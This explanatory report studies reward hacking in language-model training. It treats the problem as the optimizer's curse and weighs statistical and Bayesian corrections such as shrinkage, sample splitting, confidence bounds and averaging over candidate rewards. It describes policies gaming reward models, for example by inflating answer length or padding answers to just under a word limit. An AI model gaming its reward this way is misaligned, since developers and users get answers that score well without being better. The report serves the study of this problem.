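# What noise-based selection corrections cannot fix in reward hacking

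## What is reward hacking, and why does it look like a selection problem?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises the score its designers use to measure its performance without doing better at what they wanted. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

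Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers therefore fit the reward to human judgements, and the fitted score contains errors. Picking the answer with the highest score resembles picking the option with the highest estimate from any set of imperfect estimates, a problem statisticians and economists have studied for decades.

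### From human comparisons to a score

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure of the same name, abbreviated RLHF. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on demonstration answers written by people. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that score highly.

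The fitting step usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater picks A, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

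In one comparison from the survey, two models answered a question about who the South African president is. One gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which is correct, more careful and much longer. That one choice doesn't show which of these properties led the rater to prefer it. Many comparisons can help to separate the properties, but if good answers in the data also tend to be long, length can get some of the credit.

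In this report, the policy is the model that developers optimize, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is that model before optimization. The true reward is the quality the developers want, which they usually cannot observe. The proxy reward is the score they optimize instead.

Developers can use the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the reference policy, score each one, and return the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, they update the model's parameters over many rounds to make high-scoring responses more probable.

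Both methods move the output away from the reference policy, and the standard measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and reference policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ would rarely produce. For best-of-N, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand, so even a large best-of-N search stays fairly close to the reference policy.

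Reinforcement learning has no such built-in brake, so developers commonly subtract a penalty and maximize

average proxy reward − τ × KL(π‖π₀)

where τ sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, a form that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call exponential tilting. With a high τ the policy barely moves. With a low one, nearly all its probability ends up on the responses that score best.

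### When the score and the quality part ways

Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way around. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns one point of proxy reward and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns none, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the owner instead rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible in this example.

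That harmless case is fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant. Since hacking is almost always possible, the practical question is whether optimization leads to it. It has done so at the stage called overoptimization, where further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward.

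Answer length is a common example of reward hacking. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that, in chat training, a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

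Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) observed this during training in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They optimized Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a public reward model for 400 steps with a light KL penalty. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, its average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while its win rate, after a statistical correction for length, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, which they scored without length correction, its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 after the same training.

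The corrected win rate deserves more weight than the raw one. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that the length correction raises AlpacaEval's agreement with a large public site where people vote on answers from 0.94 to 0.98. When Li and colleagues ran the training with the same reward model but multiplied each score by a discount for length, answers averaged 859 tokens and the corrected win rate rose to 44.1. The reward model evidently carried useful information, but much of the optimization in the plain run went toward length. Plain training does not always lower the corrected win rate. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it also more than doubled the length of answers on AlpacaEval, but the corrected win rate rose slightly, from 50.2 to 53.5.

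### The optimizer's curse

Reward hacking resembles a statistical effect that can occur without a language model, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their standard example. Someone must choose among three options, each truly worth zero, but sees only estimates of their values. The estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each, taken alone, is right on average. The chooser takes the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85. The chosen option is still worth zero, so it falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

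The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Each individual estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one introduces a bias, much as the best grade out of ten exams overstates what a student usually achieves.

On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the chosen option, and normally higher. The general proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate is right on average. The truly best option is also worth at least as much as the chosen one.

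The size of the effect depends on the options. If one is much better than the rest, the chooser will usually find it, and its estimate needs little correction. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their own paper, consider three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. (The original paper reported 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.) At a spacing of three standard deviations, the overestimate drops to 0.07. Positively correlated errors also reduce the overestimate, because an error that raises every estimate equally cannot change which option is chosen.

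Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the chosen option's value and does not mean that the chooser decided badly. In the three-option example, any other choice would also have delivered zero. Even when the options differ, the one with the highest estimate may well be the best choice available.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, and the mathematics is similar. Many writers on machine learning use the term for both effects. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to best-of-N, because drawing more candidates raises the chance of returning one whose score is much higher than its quality warrants.

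### Why a high score brings a high error with it

To see the connection in numbers, write the proxy reward of a response as its true reward plus an error:

proxy = true reward + error

A response can reach a high score by being good, by having a large positive error, or by some of each. Among the top-scoring responses both quantities will therefore tend to be higher than usual. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of a response with a given score is

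score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

where Var stands for variance, and the rest of the score is error. Suppose that both have a standard deviation of one. The best of ten responses then scores 2.18 on average, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error. The best of a thousand scores about 4.58, again half and half. A hundredfold increase in the search has roughly doubled the quality and roughly doubled the overstatement with it.

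The same arithmetic applies when AI systems propose changes to themselves and keep whichever one tests best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this split for the winning proposal and adds a case in which selection does cause harm. In that case, a change lowers performance by some amount, the test noise has a standard deviation equal to that amount, and the change is accepted only if the test shows an improvement. Among accepted changes, the test overstates the effect by 1.53 times that amount on average, so a harmful change looks like a moderate gain.

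In the normal model, however, the expected true reward always rises with the score, though more slowly, so more search never hurts. Overoptimization means that the true reward eventually falls as the score rises, which Gao and colleagues observed in their experiments. They concluded that either the noise did not fit the model's assumptions or some other kind of failure was at work.

A classification by Scott Garrabrant supplies candidates for that other kind. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, set it out under the name of the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy can fail in four ways:

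- Regressional failure: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it.
- Causal failure: acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal, because the proxy went along with the goal without producing it.
- Extremal failure: optimization pushes the proxy to values where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Adversarial failure: an agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that others rely on the proxy.

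Length can fail as a proxy for quality in more than one of these ways. Gao and colleagues suggest that informative answers may be both longer and better, so padding an answer adds length but no information, which is causal failure. Alternatively, longer answers may be better only within the range that raters saw, which is extremal failure. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn in their curves to extremal failure. They did not expect adversarial failure because they judged their 2022 models too weak for it.

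The three-option example involves only regressional failure. Statisticians have well-tested remedies for that kind of failure, which pull noisy estimates toward an average (shrinkage) or choose by a cautious lower value (pessimism). It is less clear how these remedies would help with a reward model that credits length, which is a systematic error. Lapses in a rater's attention cause estimation noise, which more comparisons of the same kind will average out. But if good answers in the data are also long, more comparisons of the same kind will show the same pattern, and the model will keep crediting length with greater confidence.

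Selection exposes errors from a wrong model as well as errors from noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts accurately on randomized data and passes a check on held-out data, yet predicts a large benefit from a treatment that has none. The fitted formula is wrong in the sparsely observed region where the optimizer searches. As in the three-option example, the winner is worth less than its estimate, but here the cause is not noise. Reward hacking does resemble the optimizer's curse, but noise may explain only part of the problem.

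## What do the statistical corrections do, and when are they right?

In their 2006 paper *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler named the curse and proposed Bayesian methods as a remedy, a form of "disciplined skepticism" toward high estimates. The chooser starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how much the true values of such options usually vary. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the estimates to give a posterior, the distribution of the true values given both. The chooser then ranks the options by their posterior means (their average values under the posterior) instead of by the raw estimates.

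*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler as saying that a proper adjustment requires knowing how uncertain both the estimates and the true values are.

### How far to shrink an estimate

Suppose that the true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance A, and that each estimate V equals the true value μ plus independent normal noise with mean zero and variance B. By Bayes' rule, a candidate value of μ is more probable the closer it lies to the prior mean and the closer it lies to the estimate. The most probable μ minimizes

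(μ − m)²/A + (V − μ)²/B

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so (μ − m)/A = (V − μ)/B. Solving for μ gives

posterior mean = m + w × (V − m), where w = A / (A + B)

The posterior is also normal, so its peak is its mean. The weight w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances, which is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between the options. If the noise variance is a ninth of the prior variance, w is 0.9 and an estimate moves a tenth of the way to the prior mean. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, w is 0.1 and the estimate moves nine tenths of the way.

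Gao and colleagues gave this formula, with a prior mean of zero, for the expected true reward of a high-scoring response. When quality and error have equal variance, w is one half, so the correction halves every score.

### Why picking the winner does not bring the bias back

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment just produces a new set of estimates. If choosing the highest raw estimate leads to disappointment, why doesn't choosing the highest adjusted one?

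Smith and Winkler's answer, which another commenter quotes, is that the two kinds of estimate are unbiased in different senses. A raw estimate is right on average over many noisy measurements of the same true value. But the chooser has already seen the estimates and doesn't know the true values. A posterior mean is right on average over the true values that could lie behind those estimates. The estimates also determine which option has the highest posterior mean, so learning which option that is adds no information.

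*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of this. Given any set of estimates, the expected true value of the chosen option is by definition its posterior mean, so the expected surprise is zero. Since this holds for every set of estimates, it also holds on average across them.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a company that launches only product changes whose estimated effect passes a threshold. Looking only at launched changes divides two quantities by the chance of passing: the joint probability of effects and estimates, and the probability of the estimates alone. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the first divided by the second, so the chance of passing cancels and the posterior is unchanged.

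This argument requires that each estimate have its own true value, drawn from the prior. Mudd and colleagues contrast the company's many different changes with a single change to a recommender system that a team tests repeatedly. If the team estimates the change's effect only from the tests that passed, it needs a further correction for selection, because the lucky results all measure the same fixed effect.

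The guarantee of zero average disappointment holds across the whole range of problems that the prior describes, but not necessarily in any one of them. In the example with three worthless options, a chooser whose prior has mean zero and standard deviation one would halve the winning estimate. Over many repetitions of that problem, the average disappointment would fall only from 0.85 to 0.42.

### An honest estimate and a better choice

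A correction can give an accurate estimate of what the chosen option is worth, or it can lead to a better choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two jobs in a study of online experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a page to randomly selected visitors and adopts the most successful one.

Suppose the best version is worth 10, but the company picks one worth 8 because that version's estimated value is 11. The estimate is 3 too high, and the company loses 2 by not picking the best version. Statisticians call this loss regret. A method that lowers the estimate to 8 makes it accurate but leaves the regret at 2.

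If all options share a prior and have equally noisy estimates, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order. The options also share the weight w, so the correction moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the same point. Correcting the scores in best-of-N sampling this way therefore returns the same response as before, with a lower score.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, equal shrinkage reduces how strongly the policy is optimized but doesn't change the direction of optimization. Multiplying all rewards by w while leaving the penalty alone has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient τ by w. If w is one half, the coefficient effectively doubles and the policy stays closer to the reference policy. Developers could have reached the same policy by raising τ.

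When the noise differs between options, shrinkage can change which one is chosen, and if the prior is correct, the change improves the true value on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves this. An option's posterior mean is its expected true value given the estimates, so choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives at least as much value on average as choosing the one with the highest raw estimate.

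### Ten actions with unequal noise

An example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, shows how large the gain can be. Someone must choose among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their noise has a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is unbiased.

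The highest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking good action will have an estimate of about 12 and the best-looking bad action about 96. Choosing the action with the highest raw estimate means picking a bad one about nine times in ten.

The chooser needs a prior to apply the correction. The ten true values average −5 and each lies 15 away from that average, so a normal prior with mean −5 and standard deviation 15 matches their centre and spread.

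| | Good actions | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | −20 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 2 | 100 |
| Typical highest estimate | 12.3 | 96.3 |
| Weight w | 225/(225 + 4) = 0.98 | 225/(225 + 10,000) = 0.022 |
| Corrected estimate | 12.0 | −2.8 |

After the correction, the good action scores highest by a wide margin. A bad action would need a raw estimate of about 770, nearly eight standard deviations above its true value, to score higher.

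The correction leads to the right choice here, but the corrected values for these actions are still inaccurate. The bad action is worth −20 and gets −2.8, because its very noisy estimate carries almost no information and the corrected value stays close to the prior mean. The good action is worth 10 and gets 12.

The chooser must also know which estimates are noisy. A chooser who believed that all ten had a standard deviation of 2 would weight them all by 0.98. The best bad action would then have a corrected estimate of about 95 and still be chosen.

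### Estimating the prior from the data

The prior in this example came from the true values, which a real chooser doesn't have. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the options. The estimates vary partly because the options differ and partly because of noise, so subtracting the noise variance from the total variance gives an estimate of the prior variance. The average of the estimates can serve as the prior mean.

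This works best with many similar options. Berman and colleagues point out that the estimate of the prior variance is noisy when there are only a few options, and that shrinking toward the overall average can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest. The ten actions would be a hard case because the plain average of their estimates has a standard deviation of about 22, so the estimated prior mean could easily be far from −5.

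Geneticists have far more estimates to work with, since they measure the effects of variants across the whole genome. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes a method by Ferguson and colleagues that doesn't even need to specify the shape of the prior. It relies on Tweedie's formula, which applies when the noise is normal with variance one:

posterior mean = z + slope of log p(z)

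Here z is the estimate and p(z) is how common estimates of that size are among all variants. Where higher estimates become rarer, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. With a normal prior, it gives the same result as the shrinkage formula above.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta could test such corrections directly because the company had repeated 167 of its online experiments on new samples. Measured against the repeat tests, the average error was 1.280 thousandths for the raw estimates and 1.121 for estimates shrunk with the same prior variance throughout. A hybrid method that shrinks unusually large estimates less reduced the error to 1.012, about 21% below that of the raw estimates. Uniform shrinkage had pulled the real successes too far down. The repeat tests are noisy too, so even a perfect correction would have left some error.

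### Splitting the data and using lower bounds

Sample splitting removes the selection bias without needing a prior. The chooser divides the data into two halves, picks the winner using one half, and estimates its value using the other. Luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the estimate is unbiased. Machine learning developers do the same when they select a model on one dataset and report its performance on another. They lose this protection if they then use the second dataset to select again.

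Splitting the data makes the choice worse, because the choice then uses only half of it. Suppose two equally noisy options have true values that differ by one standard error of the difference measured on all the data. A formula in *Valuing Winners* implies that the chance of picking the worse option is 16% with all the data and 24% with half. Cross-fitting swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the two results, which recovers some of the precision lost in the valuation.

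Reinforcement learning has its own version of sample splitting. A method called Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. It updates these estimates using the highest estimate among the next available actions, which tends to be too high because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favors overestimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates from different data, using one to choose the next action and the other to value it. In Van Hasselt's experiments, it learned faster than ordinary Q-learning.

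A more cautious approach is to put a plausible lower bound on the winner's true value. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) starts from confidence intervals that together have, say, a 95% probability of containing every option's true value. If all the intervals are right, then the winner's is too, however the chooser picked the winner. The simplest construction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the options. With normal noise, each interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the estimate when there is one option, 2.81 when there are ten, and 4.06 when there are a thousand, so a much longer list widens the intervals only moderately.

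These intervals need no prior and allow any dependence between the errors of different options. They can be needlessly wide when one option is far ahead, because most of the others had no real chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, focuses on the close competitors, so its interval narrows to the ordinary one as the winner's lead grows.

Choosing the option with the highest lower bound is a form of pessimism, and it also solves the ten-action problem. With Bonferroni intervals, the best good action has a lower bound of about 12.3 − 2.81 × 2 = 6.7, while the best bad action's is about −184. If all options are equally noisy, however, every bound lies the same distance below its estimate, so pessimism, like shrinkage, leaves the ranking unchanged.

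Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations calibrated to data from Optimizely, a platform for online experiments. In the simulations, 82% of the versions had no effect, and 5,700 visitors were split evenly among two to ten versions. Choosing the version with the best raw result gave the lowest regret for every number of versions, but the corrections gave better estimates of the winner's value. With few versions, cross-fitting had the least bias and shrinkage had the smallest squared error.

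The theory predicts this because groups of equal size have nearly equal noise, so shrinkage should barely change their order. Sample splitting, meanwhile, gives up data that would help find the best version. Companies in this position should correct what they expect from the winner but keep choosing it the same way.

### What the corrections assume

The standard case for these methods rests on four assumptions:

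- There is a finite set of options, and someone fixes it before seeing the estimates.
- Each estimate is unbiased, so that its error would average out to zero over repeated measurements of the same option.
- The chooser knows how noisy each estimate is, or at least has a reliable limit on how large the errors are likely to be.
- The prior gives a sound description of how the true values vary.

Not every method needs all four. Sample splitting and confidence intervals work without a prior, and sample splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's value even when the size of the noise is unknown. According to Arbital's article, the Bayesian remedy depends on both the prior and the noise estimates, and a very wide search is likely to find the options for which either is wrong. Without a prior and noise estimates, the article adds, choosing from a large set requires very precise estimates,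 errors that mostly move together, or top options whose lead is larger than the uncertainty.

Reward models only partly satisfy these assumptions. In best-of-N sampling, the list of responses is complete before the reward model scores them. In reinforcement learning, earlier scores influence which responses the policy produces next, so the list isn't fixed in advance.

The noise is also hard to measure. A standard reward model outputs one number without a margin of error, and scoring the same response again normally returns the same number. To get a separate estimate, developers would have to train another reward model on different comparisons. Its random errors would differ from the first model's, but it could overrate long responses in the same way.

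## Does a fully Bayesian treatment of the reward solve the problem?

Shrinkage treats every error in a score as random noise of a known size, but a Bayesian prior can also describe systematic errors. If developers suspect that a reward model overrates long answers, they can include that suspicion in the prior, and the posterior will discount long answers in particular. A fully Bayesian agent would treat the score as evidence about the true reward rather than as its goal, combine it with everything else known about how scores go wrong, and pick the response with the highest expected true reward. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether this would end reward hacking.

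### The case for treating the score as evidence

The guarantee of zero average disappointment holds for any kind of error, including a bias toward length, as long as the agent's beliefs correctly describe how scores relate to true rewards. It doesn't require normal distributions or random noise.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, includes an example in which the true values of the available actions are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Each action's score is its true value plus normally distributed noise. The standard deviation of that noise varies at random from action to action, and the agent doesn't know which actions are noisiest. The expected true value first rises with the score, then falls back toward the average for very high scores, because those almost certainly come from the noisiest actions. An agent with the right beliefs therefore passes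 over the actions with the highest scores. Shrinkage with a single weight can't produce this result, because it leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued for this approach in several essays. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an agent has 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 things that people might value. It knows that people value five of them, and that they also value 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Spending x on a thing raises its level to √x. If the agent maximizes the average level of the five known things, it spends 200 on each, which raises each to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero.

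Armstrong then has the agent maximize the expected average over all 105 things that people value or might value. Some of the uncertain things need 40 times the spending to reach the same level. The known things end up at about 8, the cheap uncertain ones at about 0.8 and the costly ones at about 0.02. This is better, but the agent almost ignores the costly things, some of which people probably value.

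The last version assumes that a world can be bad because it lacks a single thing people need, so the agent maximizes the expected level of whichever valued thing is lowest. With 40 costly things on the list, people almost certainly value at least one, so the agent raises all 1,005 things to the same level, about 0.62. Armstrong concludes that people should check whether they have included all their knowledge and uncertainty before giving up on maximizing expected utility.

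The agent is equally unsure about the 100 things in the last two versions, but its behaviour improves because Armstrong gave it a better description of what people want. He also gave it a complete list of candidates, which he acknowledges is hard to produce. In the comments, he concedes that the model doesn't really handle adversarial agents.

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) applies the idea to rules that developers add after something goes wrong. Suppose they penalize answers of more than 500 words, and the policy learns to pad every answer to 499. Armstrong would have the agent treat the penalty as information about what the developers dislike, given that they reason narrowly and are often overconfident. The agent should then suspect that they dislike padding in general. Armstrong writes that this works only if the agent correctly models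 the developers' uncertainty and overconfidence.

Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious, as Armstrong shows in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). He writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown correction. If every possible correction is as likely as its opposite, the corrections average to zero, and the agent maximizes the proxy as though it were the true reward.

Armstrong then adds one fact, that maximizing the proxy would be worse than some default policy. Suppose the default earns a proxy reward of 0 and the maximizing policy earns 100. The correction for the maximizing policy must then be more than 100 below the correction for the default, and an agent that knows this will no longer simply maximize the proxy. A commenter objected that the agent could find a different policy that exploits the proxy in another way and earns nearly as much. The added fact counts against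 that policy only if the agent also knows that the two policies' errors are correlated. Armstrong had acknowledged in the essay that the agent would need other information as well.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, goes further and argues that some apparent failures are correct decisions. In his example, a robot earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct square, and it assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square and 49.9% to the right. Given those beliefs, no policy does better than going left, even though that may look like blind faith in a proxy. Armstrong argues that if this result worries us, we know something that we left out of the robot's beliefs. His position is consistent, but it makes the agent's safety depend on how complete its beliefs are.

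### Averaging over rewards that may all be wrong

Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional failure, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He starts from the intuition that an average of many slightly wrong rewards is itself a slightly wrong reward, so if optimizing one slightly wrong reward very hard is dangerous, optimizing the average that hard should be too. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but there is no obvious reason why it should withstand unlimited optimization.

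Including the true reward among the candidates doesn't remove the danger. Suppose an agent gives 20% probability to each of five candidate rewards, one of which is correct. Plan A earns 5 under every candidate. Plan B earns 10 under the four wrong candidates and 0 under the correct one. Plan B has the higher expected reward, 8 against 5, so the agent chooses it and achieves nothing of value. Demski notes that, in the worst case, a candidate needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any influence on the choice.

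Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes a true reward that grows roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something essential is a disaster under the true reward, the agent's calculation will include the disaster. If plan B is worth −20 under the correct candidate, its average drops to 4 and the agent chooses plan A. Demski agreed that such knowledge helps, but he was more interested in the fact that all plausible candidates have to fit the same data, so they should agree about a great deal.

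But the candidates agree mainly about familiar cases, because people have judged those. A hard search will go beyond these cases if higher expected rewards are available elsewhere, and may find a plan that scores very well under most candidates but terribly under one. Another commenter suggested that the agent would notice the disagreement and ask people for guidance. Demski answered that asking eventually stops being worthwhile, and that the available evidence may not be enough to distinguish the remaining candidates.

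For example, a candidate reward that credits only the information in an answer and one that also credits its length may fit the same comparisons equally well.

Instead of averaging the candidates' rewards, the agent could raise each reward to the power of that candidate's probability and multiply the results. Plan B would then score 0 and plan A would score 5. Demski mentions this rule and expects it to have problems of its own. It also abandons the maximization of expected reward, which the Bayesian argument was meant to defend.

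### What the guarantee assumes about the beliefs

The guarantee means that the agent cannot foresee disappointment from its own beliefs, but someone who keeps a record of its results might. In Demski's example, options that the agent values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, so the record-keeper would mark down every estimate in that range. A learner is calibrated if it eventually makes such corrections itself, so that its estimates match what it observes on average.

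Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration. The usual proofs assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. This assumption, called realizability, fails under misspecification. Demski thinks calibrated learning deals with much of regressional failure, because a calibrated learner can't keep seeing the same overestimate without correcting it. But calibrated learning offers little protection at extreme values that the learner has rarely observed, and a strong search tends to end up at such values.

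The AI Safety Camp team describes the same difficulty as a second level of Goodhart's law. An agent that can't compute the ideal expected reward has to maximize an estimate of it. That estimate is also a proxy, and the search will favour responses for which the estimate is too high. The agent could model the errors in its estimate, but this would create a third level with the same problem. The team still hopes that the first level of Bayesian reasoning helps, because it leaves a smaller gap to exploit, but doubts that further levels would, since the first should already contain everything the agent knows.

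### Certainty about the wrong target

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different objection in Arbital's article on "Goodhart's curse", a term he coined. Designers who want an agent to be uncertain about its reward have to define what it is uncertain about. Yudkowsky distinguishes what people truly value, the formal target the designers wrote down, and the agent's estimate of that target. Evidence brings the estimate closer to the target, but it doesn't close a gap between the target and what people value, because the agent is only estimating the target.

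In his example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it learns from what people do and say, and it heeds a warning that killing the cat would be bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and resolves its uncertainty. Under the designers' definition, the best outcome is feeding people heroin. When people shout "stop", the agent learns nothing new, because it already has all the information that the definition counts as relevant. The definition was wrong from the beginning, but the agent had been cautious because it was uncertain.

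A more ordinary version can arise in RLHF. If the formal target is the answer raters would prefer, more comparisons make the agent more certain of what raters prefer, even where something has misled the raters.

Designers might respond by keeping the agent permanently uncertain. Yudkowsky replies that if nothing can resolve the uncertainty, people's protests can't count as evidence either. He also expects that a sufficiently cautious agent would be useless, that this would tempt its programmers to exempt cases that look safe, and that a wide search would find the flaws in those exemptions.

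Armstrong answers the worry about realizability by defining people's preferences as the output of a specified process that starts from observations of them and adds normative assumptions. The correct answer is then among the agent's hypotheses by definition, but someone still has to get the process right. Demski doubts that people have a single true utility function for such a process to find.

### Priors that nobody can check

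Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a more practical objection. He accepts that Bayesian methods are correct in the abstract, but he thinks they are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. One of his examples is mass treatment for intestinal worms in places where most infections are light. The case for it extrapolates from a study in a place where infections were much heavier and included other kinds of worm, so analysts must guess how much to discount the result. If they compare many charities this way, the top charity may rank first because the guesses about it were generous. Smith would rather favour options that look good under several models, and gather more information.

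His critics replied that every method rests on disputable assumptions. If people choose the option that looks good under the most models, they will also tend to overestimate how many models favor it. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to replace Bayesian methods, but it doesn't make a poorly grounded prior more reliable.

A commenter in the same debate used coins to show how a wrong prior can do more damage as the number of options grows. Suppose a chooser betting on heads can pick an old coin, known to land heads 60% of the time, or one of several new coins. The new coins are all fair, but the chooser starts out believing that every chance of heads is equally likely. If a new coin lands heads four times in five flips, its posterior mean is 5/7, or 71%, and the chooser prefers it to the old coin. The chooser makes this mistake 19% of the time with one new coin and 98% of the time with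 twenty.

The chooser applied Bayes' rule correctly each time. Empirical Bayes would help here because the prior is wrong about all twenty coins, so their combined results would show that the coins differ very little. But an error that affects one option in many thousands may not be detectable in the data.

Priors are especially hard to judge for neural networks, including reward models, because each prior covers millions or billions of parameters whose individual meaning nobody knows. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) cites experiments by Wenzel and colleagues in which networks predicted better when the researchers sharpened the posterior well beyond what Bayes' rule prescribes. The results suggest that the usual normal prior partly caused this. The experiments measured prediction, not reward hacking, but they are a reason not to trust a default prior.

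### One faulty response in 10,000

Even a rare error can defeat the correction, as a small model shows. As in the earlier best-of-N example, true rewards and noise both have mean zero and standard deviation one, so the correct shrinkage halves every score. Now suppose that one response in 10,000 also contains a feature that the reward model scores wrongly, adding 20 to the response's score and nothing to its true reward. The agent has no information about such responses and treats the extra 20 as ordinary noise.

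The chance of drawing at least one faulty response in N samples is 1 − 0.9999^N. Whenever there is one, it gets selected, because a typical faulty response has a corrected score of about 10, while the best ordinary response among 100,000 has about 3.1.

| Responses drawn | Chance of at least one faulty response | Average true reward the agent expects | Average true reward it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
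| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 11.1 | 1.1 |

The correction works almost perfectly with ten draws, but with 100,000 the agent does no better than it did with ten. About ten of the 100,000 responses are faulty, and the agent in effect chooses the best of those. If faulty responses were also worse than average, the agent would do even worse.

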